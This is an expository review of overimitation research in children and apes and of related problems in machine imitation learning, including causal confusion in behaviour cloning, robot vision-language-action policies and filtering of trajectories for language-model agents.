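Language models often behave like pragmatic learners even though no one programmed a model of teaching into them. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three of them on instructions that left something out. When the speaker expected listeners to fill the gap from context, GPT did so 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%. A second speaker was literal, so filling the gap this way was often a mistake. When feedback suggested that it was probably wrong, GPT still did it 79% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 70%.

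The models had a milder form of the problem that Milli and Dragan describe, because they kept interpreting a literal speaker's instructions as helpful hints. People have similar difficulties. Some keep the same interpretation but become less confident, while others start to vary their guesses. These experiments used instructions, so they don't show how the models would interpret a demonstration.

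*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) proposes a way to test language models that treats teaching as a matter of degree. Its model of the teacher includes a parameter τ, between 0 and 1, for how much the teacher cares about the student's progress compared with other concerns, such as effort. A learner with such a model could estimate τ for each teacher. But Milli and Dragan's experiment with a mixed model suggests that a more flexible model of people may not lead to better guesses about their goals.

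Language models also teach, and *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) examines whether they reason about the learner's mind when they do. This matters because a pragmatic learner draws conclusions from what its teacher left out, and those conclusions have no basis if the teacher chose its examples by habit.

For demonstrations, the closest system is Zandonati and colleagues' combination of a vision-language model and a planner. It is a literal learner, because the planner scores only how sensible the demonstration would be as a way of doing the task. An engineer could make it pragmatic by having the planner also score how clearly the demonstration separates one possible intent from the others. The planner already computes what else the person could have done, which is some of the information this score would require.

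## Why children copy actions that serve no purpose

A learner that has worked out a demonstrator's goal can leave out any step that doesn't help achieve it. Children often overimitate, which means they copy steps even when they can see the steps are useless. Behaviour cloning would copy those steps too. Whether an engineer should want a robot to do the same depends partly on why children do it.

### Opaque and transparent boxes

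In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) gave the same puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked a stick into the hole beneath it, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. A barrier inside the box kept the stick in the top hole from reaching the reward, so only the steps at the front mattered. Half of each species started with an opaque version of the box, and half with a clear version that showed the barrier. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

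| Group | With the opaque box | With the clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The children copied the useless step in every condition. The chimpanzees largely dropped it once they could see that it did nothing, and those that began with the clear box mostly skipped it with the opaque one too.

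In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main experiment, she therefore told children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, then left the room. They still copied her, and they typically put the bolt and the door back before calling her in, which hid what they had done.

The groups were small, but later studies of apes had similar results. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, reports that there is still no evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant.

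Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 54 studies in *'Over-imitation'* and recommended reserving the term for copying steps that the learner could see were unnecessary. By that definition, the children overimitated only with the clear box. Copying everything was a sensible way to learn how the opaque box worked, and the chimpanzees who began with that box did much the same.

### Children trained to spot silly actions

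In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named the behaviour and tried to stop children from doing it. They first trained 63 children, averaging about four years old. An adult took a toy dinosaur out of each of eight familiar containers, usually adding a pointless step, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which steps he had needed and which were silly, and praised them for spotting the silly ones.

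The adult then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again including a useless step, such as removing a bolt with a wand. He told the child to get the turtle out however they wanted and left the room. Each child tried two of three such objects. Another 62 children had the same training but never saw him open the objects.

Few children in this baseline group used the useless mechanisms, but children who had watched the adult often did. Lyons and colleagues report odds ratios of 147 for an object called the Puzzle Box, 21.9 for the Cage and 5.1 for the Dome. The odds are the number of children who used the mechanism divided by the number who did not. If 5% of a baseline group used it, an odds ratio of 5.1 would mean that 21% of those who had watched the adult did, and a ratio of 147 would mean 89%. Children who had scored best in training copied as often as the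 rest.

The children did not copy every detail, however. The useless step with the Cage was to turn a metal basket, and some children saw the adult turn it by an awkward handle. Of those who then turned the basket, 78% used an easier grip. That they still turned it, but in an easier way, suggests that they thought turning the basket mattered.

After each child finished, the adult said the study was over and gave the child a prize. He then pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he rushed to prepare for the next participant. Of the three objects, the Cage, the Dome and the Puzzle Box, copying fell significantly only with the Puzzle Box, and children still used its useless mechanism about four times as often as the baseline group.

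Lyons and colleagues also warned 29 new children that the adult might do something "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. These children did not copy significantly less than those who had heard no warning. But the groups were small, and the p-value for the Puzzle Box was about 0.10, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Children did stop copying when a gap separated the useless action from the turtle. Before giving the warning, the adult had shown the same 29 children a new object in two halves. He performed a useless action on one half and took the turtle out of the other. For some children a connector joined the halves, and for others a gap separated them. Children copied the useless action more often when the halves were joined (odds ratio 5.3, p = 0.04). With the gap, they did it no more often than expected by chance, based on the behaviour of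 25 children who had seen no demonstration.

### Four explanations

Lyons and colleagues explain their results by automatic causal encoding. On this account, watching an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object makes a child believe that the action is necessary for the object to work, even if the child can see that it isn't. This belief could persist despite training, a warning and the end of the study, but not when a physical gap ruled out any mechanism connecting the action to the result.

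Andrew Whiten and colleagues proposed a looser strategy, "copy all, refine later", in which the learner copies every step as a precaution and drops the useless ones with experience. Other psychologists think children copy for social reasons. The table sets out four explanations.

| Account | Why the child copies | What should reduce copying |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic causal encoding | The child believes that the object needs the action | Signs that the action was an accident or could not possibly work |
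| Copy all, refine later | Copying everything is a safe way to start with something new | Experience of succeeding without the step |
| Affiliation | The child wants to be like the demonstrator or share the activity | The demonstrator leaving, or being unpleasant |
| Norm learning | The child takes the step as part of the proper way to do the task | Signs that only the result matters |

Neither social account easily explains the experiment with the two halves, because a child could please an adult or follow a rule just as well with a gap between the halves. But the accounts can be combined, and a three-year-old may copy for different reasons than an eight-year-old.

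### Whether children think the step is necessary

If automatic causal encoding were the whole explanation, children would think the actions they copy do something. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested this with 94 children aged five to eight. The children watched an adult do five simple tasks with familiar objects, such as taking a toy duck out of a box. Each demonstration included a pointless action, such as tapping the lid twice. Although an experimenter then asked the children to do each task as quickly as possible, 62% of them copied at least one pointless action.

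Afterwards, the children rated the actions on a five-point scale from sensible to silly. They rated pointless actions as sillier when they had copied them than when they had left them out. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), but automatic causal encoding predicts the opposite. However, because the ratings came after the copying, some children may not have noticed that an action was silly until they were doing it.

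Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Kenward and others in which five-year-olds said what they were going to do before doing it. The children could explain what the necessary step was for, but many who planned to perform the useless one said they didn't know why. According to Marsh and colleagues, only 10% gave a causal reason for it. This is consistent with "copy all, refine later", since children can copy a step as a precaution without a theory of what it does. Children may also hold beliefs about objects that they can't put into words.

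Children even copy useless actions that come after the demonstrator has achieved the goal. Hoehl and colleagues cite an experiment from 2015 in which they did so at high rates. An action performed after the reward is out of the box can't have helped to get it out, so this is the clearest evidence that false beliefs about the mechanism are not the only cause. (A child might still think that the extra action resets the box.)

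### Who is watching

If children copy useless actions to affiliate with the person who showed them, their copying should depend on who is present. In a 2011 experiment by Nielsen and Blank, described by Hoehl and colleagues, children watched two adults open a box, one with useless actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other gave the box to the child. Children performed the useless actions if the adult who had demonstrated them stayed, but not if that adult had left. All the children had seen the box opened without the useless actions, so ignorance of the quicker method can't explain the difference. But an adult was always in the room, so the experiment doesn't explain why children copy when they are alone.

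Marsh and colleagues showed some children a live demonstration and others a video. Children copied an average of 2.9 of the five pointless actions after the live version and 1.2 after the video. This also fits the idea that children copy to affiliate, although a video may simply be harder to learn from. More surprisingly, older children were less likely to copy the pointless action when the demonstrator looked at them just before it. Marsh and colleagues suggest that eye contact may have made these children think about the action, and so notice that it was pointless.

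Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, removed the social setting almost entirely. They put a clear puzzle box like Horner and Whiten's among the interactive exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor removed the bolt, poked the stick into the useless top hole, got a funny note out through the front, laughed, put everything back and walked away. Of the 100 visitors who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 copied at least part of the useless sequence. Only 18 of 121 visitors did any of it without a demonstration. Young children, older children and adults copied at about the same rate. Everyone said afterwards that they had not known they were in an experiment.

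The researchers recorded what visitors did by watching them and knew who had seen the demonstration, but observation error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Affiliation and teaching also seem unlikely explanations, because the visitors had no reason to please a stranger who had already left, and nobody had taught them anything. Whiten and colleagues also doubt that norm learning was responsible, because visitors saw one person use the box once. But norm learning seems harder to rule out, since visitors to a science exhibit may well assume that there is a right way to work it and that the person in front of them has read the instructions.

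Studies of autistic children also test the affiliation explanation, since many autistic children pay less attention to social cues. Hoehl and colleagues cite two studies in which autistic children copied fewer useless actions than other children, and two that found no difference.

### The proper way to do it

If children copy useless steps because they have learned them as norms, they should object when someone else leaves one out. Affiliation does not predict this, because a child who only wanted to be like the adult would have little reason to correct someone else. In experiments by Kenward and by Keupp and others, preschoolers watched an adult use an object with an unnecessary step and then saw a puppet use it without that step. Many protested, sometimes even after the puppet had achieved the goal, and some said the puppet was doing it wrong.

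Hoehl and colleagues report that children also copy more when an adult presents the actions as a custom rather than as a way to get something done. They copy less when the useless action would make the experimenter lose a valued possession. Children therefore seem to weigh the custom against the harm, which is hard to explain if copying is automatic.

Whiten and colleagues point out, though, that the warm-up in Kenward's study had encouraged children to do what an adult did and to help correct a puppet's mistakes. The children may have protested because they were still playing that game.

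One result can support opposite explanations. In a 2011 study by Lyons and others, children raced an orangutan puppet to get a reward and kept losing because they stuck to an inefficient method. Lyons and others took this as a sign that the children thought the useless steps were necessary. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have been playing fair because they assumed everyone, including the orangutan, had to use that method.

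Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, reasoned that children should be more likely to see a pointless action as a convention when two people perform it together. They tested 101 children aged three to six in Vienna and Budapest, but the children copied at similar rates whether one person or two gave the demonstration. Coordination, whether between one demonstrator's two hands or between two people, made no clear difference either. Because the puzzle box was made of wood, the children couldn't fully see its mechanism, so some of the copying may have been ordinary learning about how the box worked.

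### Children who then see a quicker way

"Copy all, refine later" predicts that children will drop a useless step once they know the task works without it. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which five-year-olds first watched an adult perform several useless actions while getting a token out of a box, then a second adult get one out directly. The children were alone each time they tried the box. They copied the useless actions equally often whether the first adult had talked to them or ignored them, so ostensive cues were not needed to start the copying.

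Whether children stopped copying the useless actions depended on whether the adults addressed them. Children switched to the quicker method when the second adult, who demonstrated it, addressed them, but kept performing the useless actions when the first adult had addressed them and the second ignored them. The quick demonstration gave the same evidence about the box in both cases, which suggests that children were also learning which adult's method to adopt.

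Reversing the order has a stronger effect. In a 2018 experiment by Schleihauf and others, children who saw the quick method first performed no useless actions. When another adult then demonstrated the long method, the children added useless actions only about as often as children who had never seen a demonstration. In one study, five-year-olds who had explored a box by themselves were also less likely to copy useless actions later, although other studies have found that familiarity with the object doesn't eliminate copying.

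Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, combine the causal and social explanations. They propose that children quickly copy any action that looks as if it might work, such as pushing a button, without considering its purpose or who performed it. Children stop and think when an action is clearly ineffective or when they discover a quicker method, and their feelings about the demonstrator and the rules influence what they copy only at that point.

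To test this, Schleihauf and Hoehl had 61 five-year-olds watch one adult tear up another's picture while a third comforted the victim and offered a new one. For 33 of the children, the wrongdoer then demonstrated a puzzle box with four useless actions: clapping, tapping a stick on the palm, and pushing a lever and pressing a button on the box. The helper later demonstrated the quick method. For the other 28, the roles were reversed. A baseline group of 28 children saw no demonstration. The table shows the share of children who performed each action.

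| When the children tried the box | Clapped | Tapped the stick | Pushed the lever | Pressed the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no demonstration | 0% | 0% | 50% | 11% |
| After the wrongdoer's useless actions | 12% | 24% | 58% | 67% |
| After the helper's quick method | 9% | 9% | 36% | 42% |
| After the helper's useless actions | 21% | 54% | 57% | 82% |
| After the wrongdoer's quick method | 14% | 21% | 32% | 54% |

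Lever pushes are weak evidence of copying, because half of the children pushed the lever without having seen anyone do so. Button presses are better evidence. Two-thirds of the children pressed the button after watching someone press it, even though that person had just torn up someone else's picture. Overall, the children did not copy the helper significantly more than the wrongdoer, which counts against affiliation as the main reason for copying at this stage. They also acted on the box much more often than they clapped or tapped the stick, which the dual-process account predicts but a purely social account does not.

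The evidence for the second part of the account is weaker. After seeing the quick method, only children who had learned the useless actions from the helper still performed them significantly more than the baseline group did. Schleihauf and Hoehl take this as a sign that the children had begun to consider who had shown them what. But significance in only one group does not establish a difference between the groups, and when the researchers compared the two declines directly, they found no significant difference.

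*Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* (Marin, Richert and Fong, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Sommer and others in which preschoolers overimitated robots, but less than they overimitated people. It also cites a 2025 study by Hu and Li in which a robot's efficient demonstration did not reduce overimitation in five- and six-year-olds. If children only wanted to know how the object worked, a robot that got the reward quickly should have been as convincing as a person. The contrast with human demonstrations therefore suggests that children care whose method it is, unless they think a robot can do things to the object that they can't.

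### Age and culture

Overimitation usually increases with age, which suggests it isn't simply a mistake that children grow out of. In studies with a transparent puzzle box, 23-month-olds copied almost none of the useless actions, preschoolers copied many, and adults copied nearly all of them. Hoehl and colleagues mention an exception in which five-year-olds copied fewer useless actions than three-year-olds during familiar activities such as making a sandwich. The general increase may therefore depend on how unfamiliar the object is.

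Hoehl and colleagues report overimitation in every society studied, including among San children in southern Africa, Aboriginal Australian children, and children in Japan and Vanuatu. But how much children copy and the age at which they start both vary. Berl and Hewlett tested children aged four to seven from the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, and found almost no overimitation. These children overimitated about as often as Western two-year-olds and much less often than children from the neighbouring Ngandu. Aka adults, however, overimitated as much as Western adults.

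This result is hard to reconcile with automatic causal encoding, because if watching a deliberate action automatically distorted a child's beliefs about an object, Aka children should have been affected too. Hewlett and others suggest that the difference comes from how egalitarian a society is and how its parents care for children. That is plausible, but a comparison of a few societies can't separate these causes from schooling or from familiarity with boxes and experimenters.

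The purpose adults give for an action affects children's copying more in some places than in others. Children in Vanuatu and the United States both copied at high rates when adults presented actions as a convention, but children in Vanuatu copied more than American children when adults presented the actions as a means to an end. In a separate study, parents in Vanuatu were more likely than American parents to regard conforming as intelligent and good behaviour. Children may therefore learn from their parents how much copying people expect of them.

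A difference in wealth seems to matter less. In *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017) tested 208 children aged five to twelve in a French city and in rural Serbia. The children had to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to get a small bucket out of a jar. Some of those who failed watched an adult wrap a string around the jar and then make the hook. About a third of them copied the string, with no clear difference between the countries. Boys copied it more than girls did, but Schleihauf and Hoehl found no such difference.

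### How much the results depend on the method

A third is a low rate for children of this age, and the task may be the reason. By Frick and colleagues' count, about 60% of earlier studies used Horner and Whiten's puzzle box, in which the demonstrator uses the same stick for the useless and the useful steps. A child who concentrates on the stick will see both as part of one routine. In the jar task, the string was a separate object, and the children had already tried to solve the problem themselves. Frick and colleagues also counted children as copying only if they wrapped the string all the way round before touching the pipe cleaner.

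Hoehl and colleagues list many other differences between studies, including the number of demonstrations, the instructions, whether an adult stays in the room and whether there is a baseline group. Some of these may explain contradictory findings. For example, children in the study by Lyons and colleagues kept copying after the study was supposedly over, but most children in a 2015 study by McGuigan and Robertson switched to the efficient method at that point. Hoehl and colleagues also suspect that the playful atmosphere of most experiments increases copying, because children may expect a game to have rules and see no need to hurry.

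Marin and colleagues add three criticisms. The first is that nearly all the experimental tasks end in something visible, such as a toy or a necklace, while many of the customs that overimitation is supposed to explain do not. For example, a family that bakes bread to welcome its ancestors' spirits can't check whether the spirits came. Puzzle-box experiments may therefore reveal little about how children learn rituals.

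Scoring is another problem because most studies record only whether a child performed an action. If an adult taps a box three times with a stick held in three fingers, a child who grabs the stick in a fist and taps once gets the same score as one who reproduces every detail. Many studies also ignore the order of the actions. This scoring fits Hoehl and colleagues' definition of overimitation as copying steps that are visibly unnecessary. But Marin and colleagues define it as near-identical reproduction of the whole sequence, and the child who used a fist would barely qualify. Researchers using these two definitions could disagree about how common overimitation is even when they watch the same video.

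Marin and colleagues are also concerned about what happens around the demonstration. Experimenters play with children beforehand, which could affect how much a child wants to be like them, but they seldom describe this play in their papers. Children also ask questions, and a reply such as "do it however you want" may change what they do next. A child who badly wants a reward, such as a sticker, may copy everything to be safe.

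Some of the newest experiments vary the demonstrator. Bach and Pauen (2026) compared parents at home with experimenters in the laboratory as models for children aged four to seven, and Mackie and others (2025) studied parents as models for five-year-olds. According to Marin and colleagues, children copied familiar people more in some studies and strangers or non-human models more in others. Mackie and others also recorded children trying to correct the demonstrator, which most scoring systems would miss. Pauen and Bach (2025), who also studied four- to seven-year-olds, found that how copying changed with age depended on the task and the particular useless action.

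Despite these problems, comparing a demonstration group with a baseline group given the same object still shows that watching someone makes people add useless steps. Researchers have found this in laboratories, nurseries and a zoo. Comparing rates between studies is much less reliable, because a different box, stricter scoring or an adult in the room could produce the same difference as age or culture. Studies that favour causal explanations have also tended to leave younger children alone with mechanical objects, while many that favour social explanations kept an adult in the room or used simple objects with older children. An experiment that independently varied the child's age, the type of object and the adult's presence would show how much of the disagreement comes from these choices.

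## Deciding which demonstrated steps are necessary

A child or robot that sees an adult tap a box before opening it has to decide whether to tap as well. Tapping has a small, certain cost in effort. Leaving it out risks a larger loss, because the box may stay shut. Suppose the step costs c to perform, the learner loses L by omitting it when it matters, and the learner thinks it matters with probability p. Copying always costs c, while omitting costs pL on average, so the learner should copy the step if

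p > c / L

If a step takes 1 unit of effort and skipping it when it is necessary causes a loss L of 50, a 2% chance that it is necessary is enough to justify doing it. A cook who is 90% sure that one of the soaking steps for cassava does nothing should therefore still do that step. The rule also covers social reasons, since a child who expects adults to object if she skips the tap has a higher L.

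The threshold rises if the learner will do the task many times, since leaving the step out once can show whether it matters. Over N occasions, copying the step every time costs Nc. Leaving it out the first time costs nothing if the step is useless and L + (N − 1)c if it matters, so the learner should copy from the start only if p > Nc / (L + (N − 1)c). With the same cost and loss as before, the threshold is 2% for one occasion, 17% for ten and 67% for a hundred. This calculation assumes that a failure shows at once and does no lasting damage, which is reasonable for folding shirts but not for preparing cassava.

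### How preschoolers narrow a sequence down

Watching several demonstrations helps a learner judge which steps are necessary. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of someone who wipes their hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. After watching them make one sandwich, a learner might think the wiping is part of the recipe. After several, the learner may notice that the person always turns the lid but only sometimes wipes their hands, which suggests that the wiping is unnecessary.

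They tested this with 81 children, aged four and a half on average. An adult said she didn't know how to make a toy play music, then tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling. Another 27 children saw one of these sets of sequences from an adult who said she would show them how the toy worked. In the table, each letter is an action, a plus sign means that music played, and the last four columns show how many children did each thing on their first try.

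| Adult | Sequences shown | A full successful sequence | Only B, then C | Only C | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know | ABC+, DEC, ABC+, EDC, ABC+ | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Didn't know | ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Didn't know | ABC+, ADC+, DBC+, AEC+, EBC+ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Teacher | ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

In the second row, music played only when the sequence ended in B then C. Seven children did just those two actions, although nobody had shown them those two alone. In the third row, every sequence worked, and eight children did only the final action. If children automatically took every deliberate action to be necessary, as Lyons and colleagues proposed, they would have copied all three actions throughout.

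When the adult posed as a teacher, no child shortened the sequence to B and C, even though the evidence about the toy was the same. Children apparently assumed that a teacher had a reason for every action. But unlike the earlier adult, this one both knew how the toy worked and was teaching, so the experiment can't separate the effects of her knowledge and her teaching. The toy also hid its mechanism, so copying all three actions is not overimitation in the strict sense.

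The Bayesian model behind the experiment considers every set of sequences that might make the toy play. It discards the sets that the demonstrations contradict and weighs the rest by a prior. The prior probability that a sequence of n actions works is

1 / (1 + ((1 − r) / r) × exp(−b(n − 2)))

A small r means the learner expects few sequences to work. A positive b means the learner favours longer sequences, assuming that adults seldom do anything pointless. With the values that best fit the children, r = 0.1 and b = 1.4, the prior probability that a sequence works is 3% for one action, 10% for two and 31% for three. After seeing only ABC and DBC succeed, the model performs BC 34% of the time, each full sequence 28% of the time and C 9% of the time.

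When the demonstrator is a teacher, the model also includes the probability that someone who knew the answer would choose these demonstrations, as in the model of teaching by Shafto and colleagues. A teacher who knew that B and C were enough could have shown only those, so the longer sequences are evidence that three actions are necessary. The model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with the behaviour of the first 81 children and, with the same settings, at 0.99 with that of the children who saw a teacher. The second correlation is the better test because the researchers did not fit the settings to those children's behaviour, although it is based on only a few kinds of response.

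The model has no term for the effort an action takes or the consequences of failure. Under the copy-or-omit rule, nearly all the children should have copied all three actions, because one more squeeze takes almost no effort. The seven who skipped the squeeze may have felt that failing would matter little, since they could try again.

### Toddlers and the extra step

Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, compared teaching with deliberate action that was not teaching. They showed 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months a box that gave out stickers. An adult performed two actions, such as spinning a dial and pulling a lever, but only the second was necessary. In one session both actions were on the same box, and in another the first was on a separate box beside it. For some toddlers, the adult fiddled with the box while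 reading a clipboard and never noticed the sticker. For others, the adult watched the box but ignored the child. For the rest, the adult made eye contact, said the child's name and told them to look.

The toddlers copied the first action more often when it was on the box that gave the sticker (p < 0.001), but the adult's manner made no significant difference (p = 0.30). Overall, they copied the first action only 12% of the time, compared with 67% for children aged three to five in the same task. *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information* (Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, 2025) reports the preschool version, with 39 children and 21 capuchin monkeys. Causal plausibility and the demonstrator's communicative cues affected copying in both species, but the researchers think that only the children may have understood the cues as teaching.

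Tecwyn and colleagues conclude that responding to ostensive cues is not enough for a child to reason about teaching, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The model that best fitted the toddlers' behaviour ignored teaching and distinguished deliberate actions from unknowing ones. A model that included teaching fitted almost as well (the difference was 0.92, and statisticians usually disregard differences under 2). In the best-fitting model, the toddlers also began by expecting, with 93% probability, that a single action would be enough.

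That expectation leaves little for a teacher to change. The table shows a simplified version in which either the second action is enough or both are necessary. It applies one round of reasoning about the teacher and assumes that the teacher demonstrates only sequences that work.

| Belief that both actions are necessary, before watching | After an unknowing adult | After a deliberate adult | After a teacher |
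|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 7% | 7% | 13% | 14% |

A toddler who reasoned perfectly about teaching, but doubted that getting a sticker ever takes two actions, would behave almost the same with the teacher as with the silent adult. But in single-action experiments that Tecwyn and colleagues cite, 18- and 24-month-olds copied more after communicative cues. Physical plausibility therefore seems to guide copying by age two, while the influence of teaching may depend on how much the child has to learn at once.

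### What a cloned policy does with a useless step

Behaviour cloning does not estimate p, c or L. In its training loss, omitting a pointless tap counts as much as omitting a tap that releases a latch. If every demonstration includes the tap, the policy will tap. If a cook wipes her hands in three of ten sandwich demonstrations, a policy that samples its actions will wipe its hands about 30% of the time. A child who saw the same ten demonstrations could conclude that wiping is unnecessary.

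A cloned policy can also perform a necessary step for the wrong reason. In causal confusion, an imitation learner relies on features that accompany the demonstrator's actions but do not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two cars that learn from the same human driver. One sees the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians.

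Training doesn't expose the mistake because the wrong rule fits the recordings so well. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains five stops of 20 frames each, and the light lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. But once the policy drives instead of the human, the light depends on the policy's own braking. It stays off until the car brakes, so a car that follows the rule never starts to brake.

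More information can make imitation worse. De Haan and colleagues report an earlier driving experiment by Wang and others in which some policies also received the car's recent path as input.

| Input | Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

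The policies given the path as input predicted the driver's actions more accurately but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simple control tasks and Atari games when they added the previous action to the input. An engineer who chose between such policies by their accuracy on recorded demonstrations would therefore choose the one that performs worse.

### Finding the real cause

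De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as the remedy. With n features in the input, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes, which is 8 for three features and more than a billion for thirty. They train one network that also receives a list of the features it may use, chosen at random during training. To find the best list, they either run the policy in the environment with different lists and keep those that score well, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the choice of list most affects the policy's action.

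On two control tasks, trying out the lists brought performance close to that of a policy without the misleading feature after tens of runs. Expert queries also helped, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for one task and tens of thousands for the other. On the three Atari games, expert queries were ineffective, but trial runs worked fully on two. Trial runs require a score for each run and an environment where failure is safe. The method also works best when each feature describes a separate aspect of the scene, and raw camera pixels do not. The researchers had added the misleading features themselves, so these tests were simpler than driving on a real road.

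Two later methods need neither expert queries nor rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with policies that learn to repeat their previous action. Because the method targets this one known problem, it can work from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the situation in which a task starts and use the results to decide which features to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a true cause, and they applied it to two small control problems.

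### Robot policies in 2026

Causal confusion is still common in robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, review cases in which stopped cars stay stopped, policies repeat their last action, and robots act on the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another. DAgger is more general but requires a lot of expert labeling. Some researchers attribute the same failures to the shift in situations once the policy takes control, without calling them causal confusion.

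Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained vision-language-action models on two simulated tasks, each always filmed from its own angle, then gave the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. π0 attempted the task that matched the camera in 99% of these trials, and its successor π0.5 in all of them. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, but it completed the requested task only 10% of the time. All three models trained on the same data for these tasks, so a model's design and earlier training also affect which shortcuts it takes.

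Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a classifier that predicts the task from the image features, while training changes those features so that the classifier fails. The instruction then becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the image features. With scrubbing, π0 stopped following the camera and completed the requested task in 48% of the mismatched trials, up from 0%. π0.5 improved in only two of three training runs, and its success in familiar conditions fell from 66% to 45%. On a real robot, one model had followed the cup's colour and the background in every mismatched trial, and after scrubbing it followed the instruction in every one. All the experiments involved only two tasks at a time, and the method needs a label for each task.

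Guo and colleagues describe a new instance of this problem and a simple fix. In their setup, a large robot model stays fixed while a small add-on learns from a human operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong. The add-on is trained to output the difference between the operator's action and the model's. If it receives the model's action as input, it can cancel that action exactly by copying it with a minus sign. They prove that training the add-on is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which requires more data than a few corrections provide. So they hide the model's action from the add-on, much as masking the dashboard hides the brake light. With two hours of human data, their full method raised π0.5's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

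Results on LIBERO-Plus, a test that changes camera positions, lighting and other details, vary widely. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.1% for a policy trained to predict features of future scenes that don't depend on such details, 11.4 points above the best alternative. Guo and colleagues report 99.6% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, with careful prompting and no further training. Guo and colleagues used selected tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a model whose abilities don't come from a narrow set of demonstrations may be less likely to rely on their incidental details.

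### Useless steps in language-model agents

Language-model agents, which do tasks by taking many actions with software tools, provide a closer parallel to overimitation. Developers often train a smaller model to clone the recorded runs of a stronger one, keeping only the runs that succeed. But a successful run can contain useless steps. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) found that in runs that fixed software bugs, 7% to 9% of file views, depending on the teacher model, revisited content the agent had already seen. The paper's method uses the human developer's fix to judge which steps uncover something necessary, then keeps short runs made of those steps. Training on these runs raised the share of problems solved by up to 10.8 percentage points and lowered cost by about 15%.

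A small share of bad examples can do a lot of harm. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) adapted DAgger by letting a student model start each task and an expert model take over partway. They kept only the runs that passed the software tests, then removed any in which the agent repeated the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. This second filter removed under 4% of the larger student's runs, but without it the share of problems solved fell from 40% to 36.4%. For the smaller student, the filter removed about 8% of runs, and skipping it lowered the share solved from 17% to 11%, below the model's score of 13.3% before this training.

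The clone may also get stuck more than its teacher did. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models trained on successful runs by GPT-4.1 kept returning to searches and code that had already failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between a new step and the most similar earlier one came close to 0.9 in some cases. This resembles the copycat problem, since the agent's past actions are part of its input, though Cao and colleagues did not test for that cause. They raised success rates by penalising each student run in proportion to how much more repetitive it was than the teacher's.

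Other developers filter the data with hand-written rules. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) removes repetition and malformed tool calls from expert runs before cloning them. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) trains an agent to find evidence in long videos, using runs that include deliberate wrong turns. The agent sees the wrong turns as context, but its training loss covers only the actions worth imitating, such as backing out of a wrong turn.

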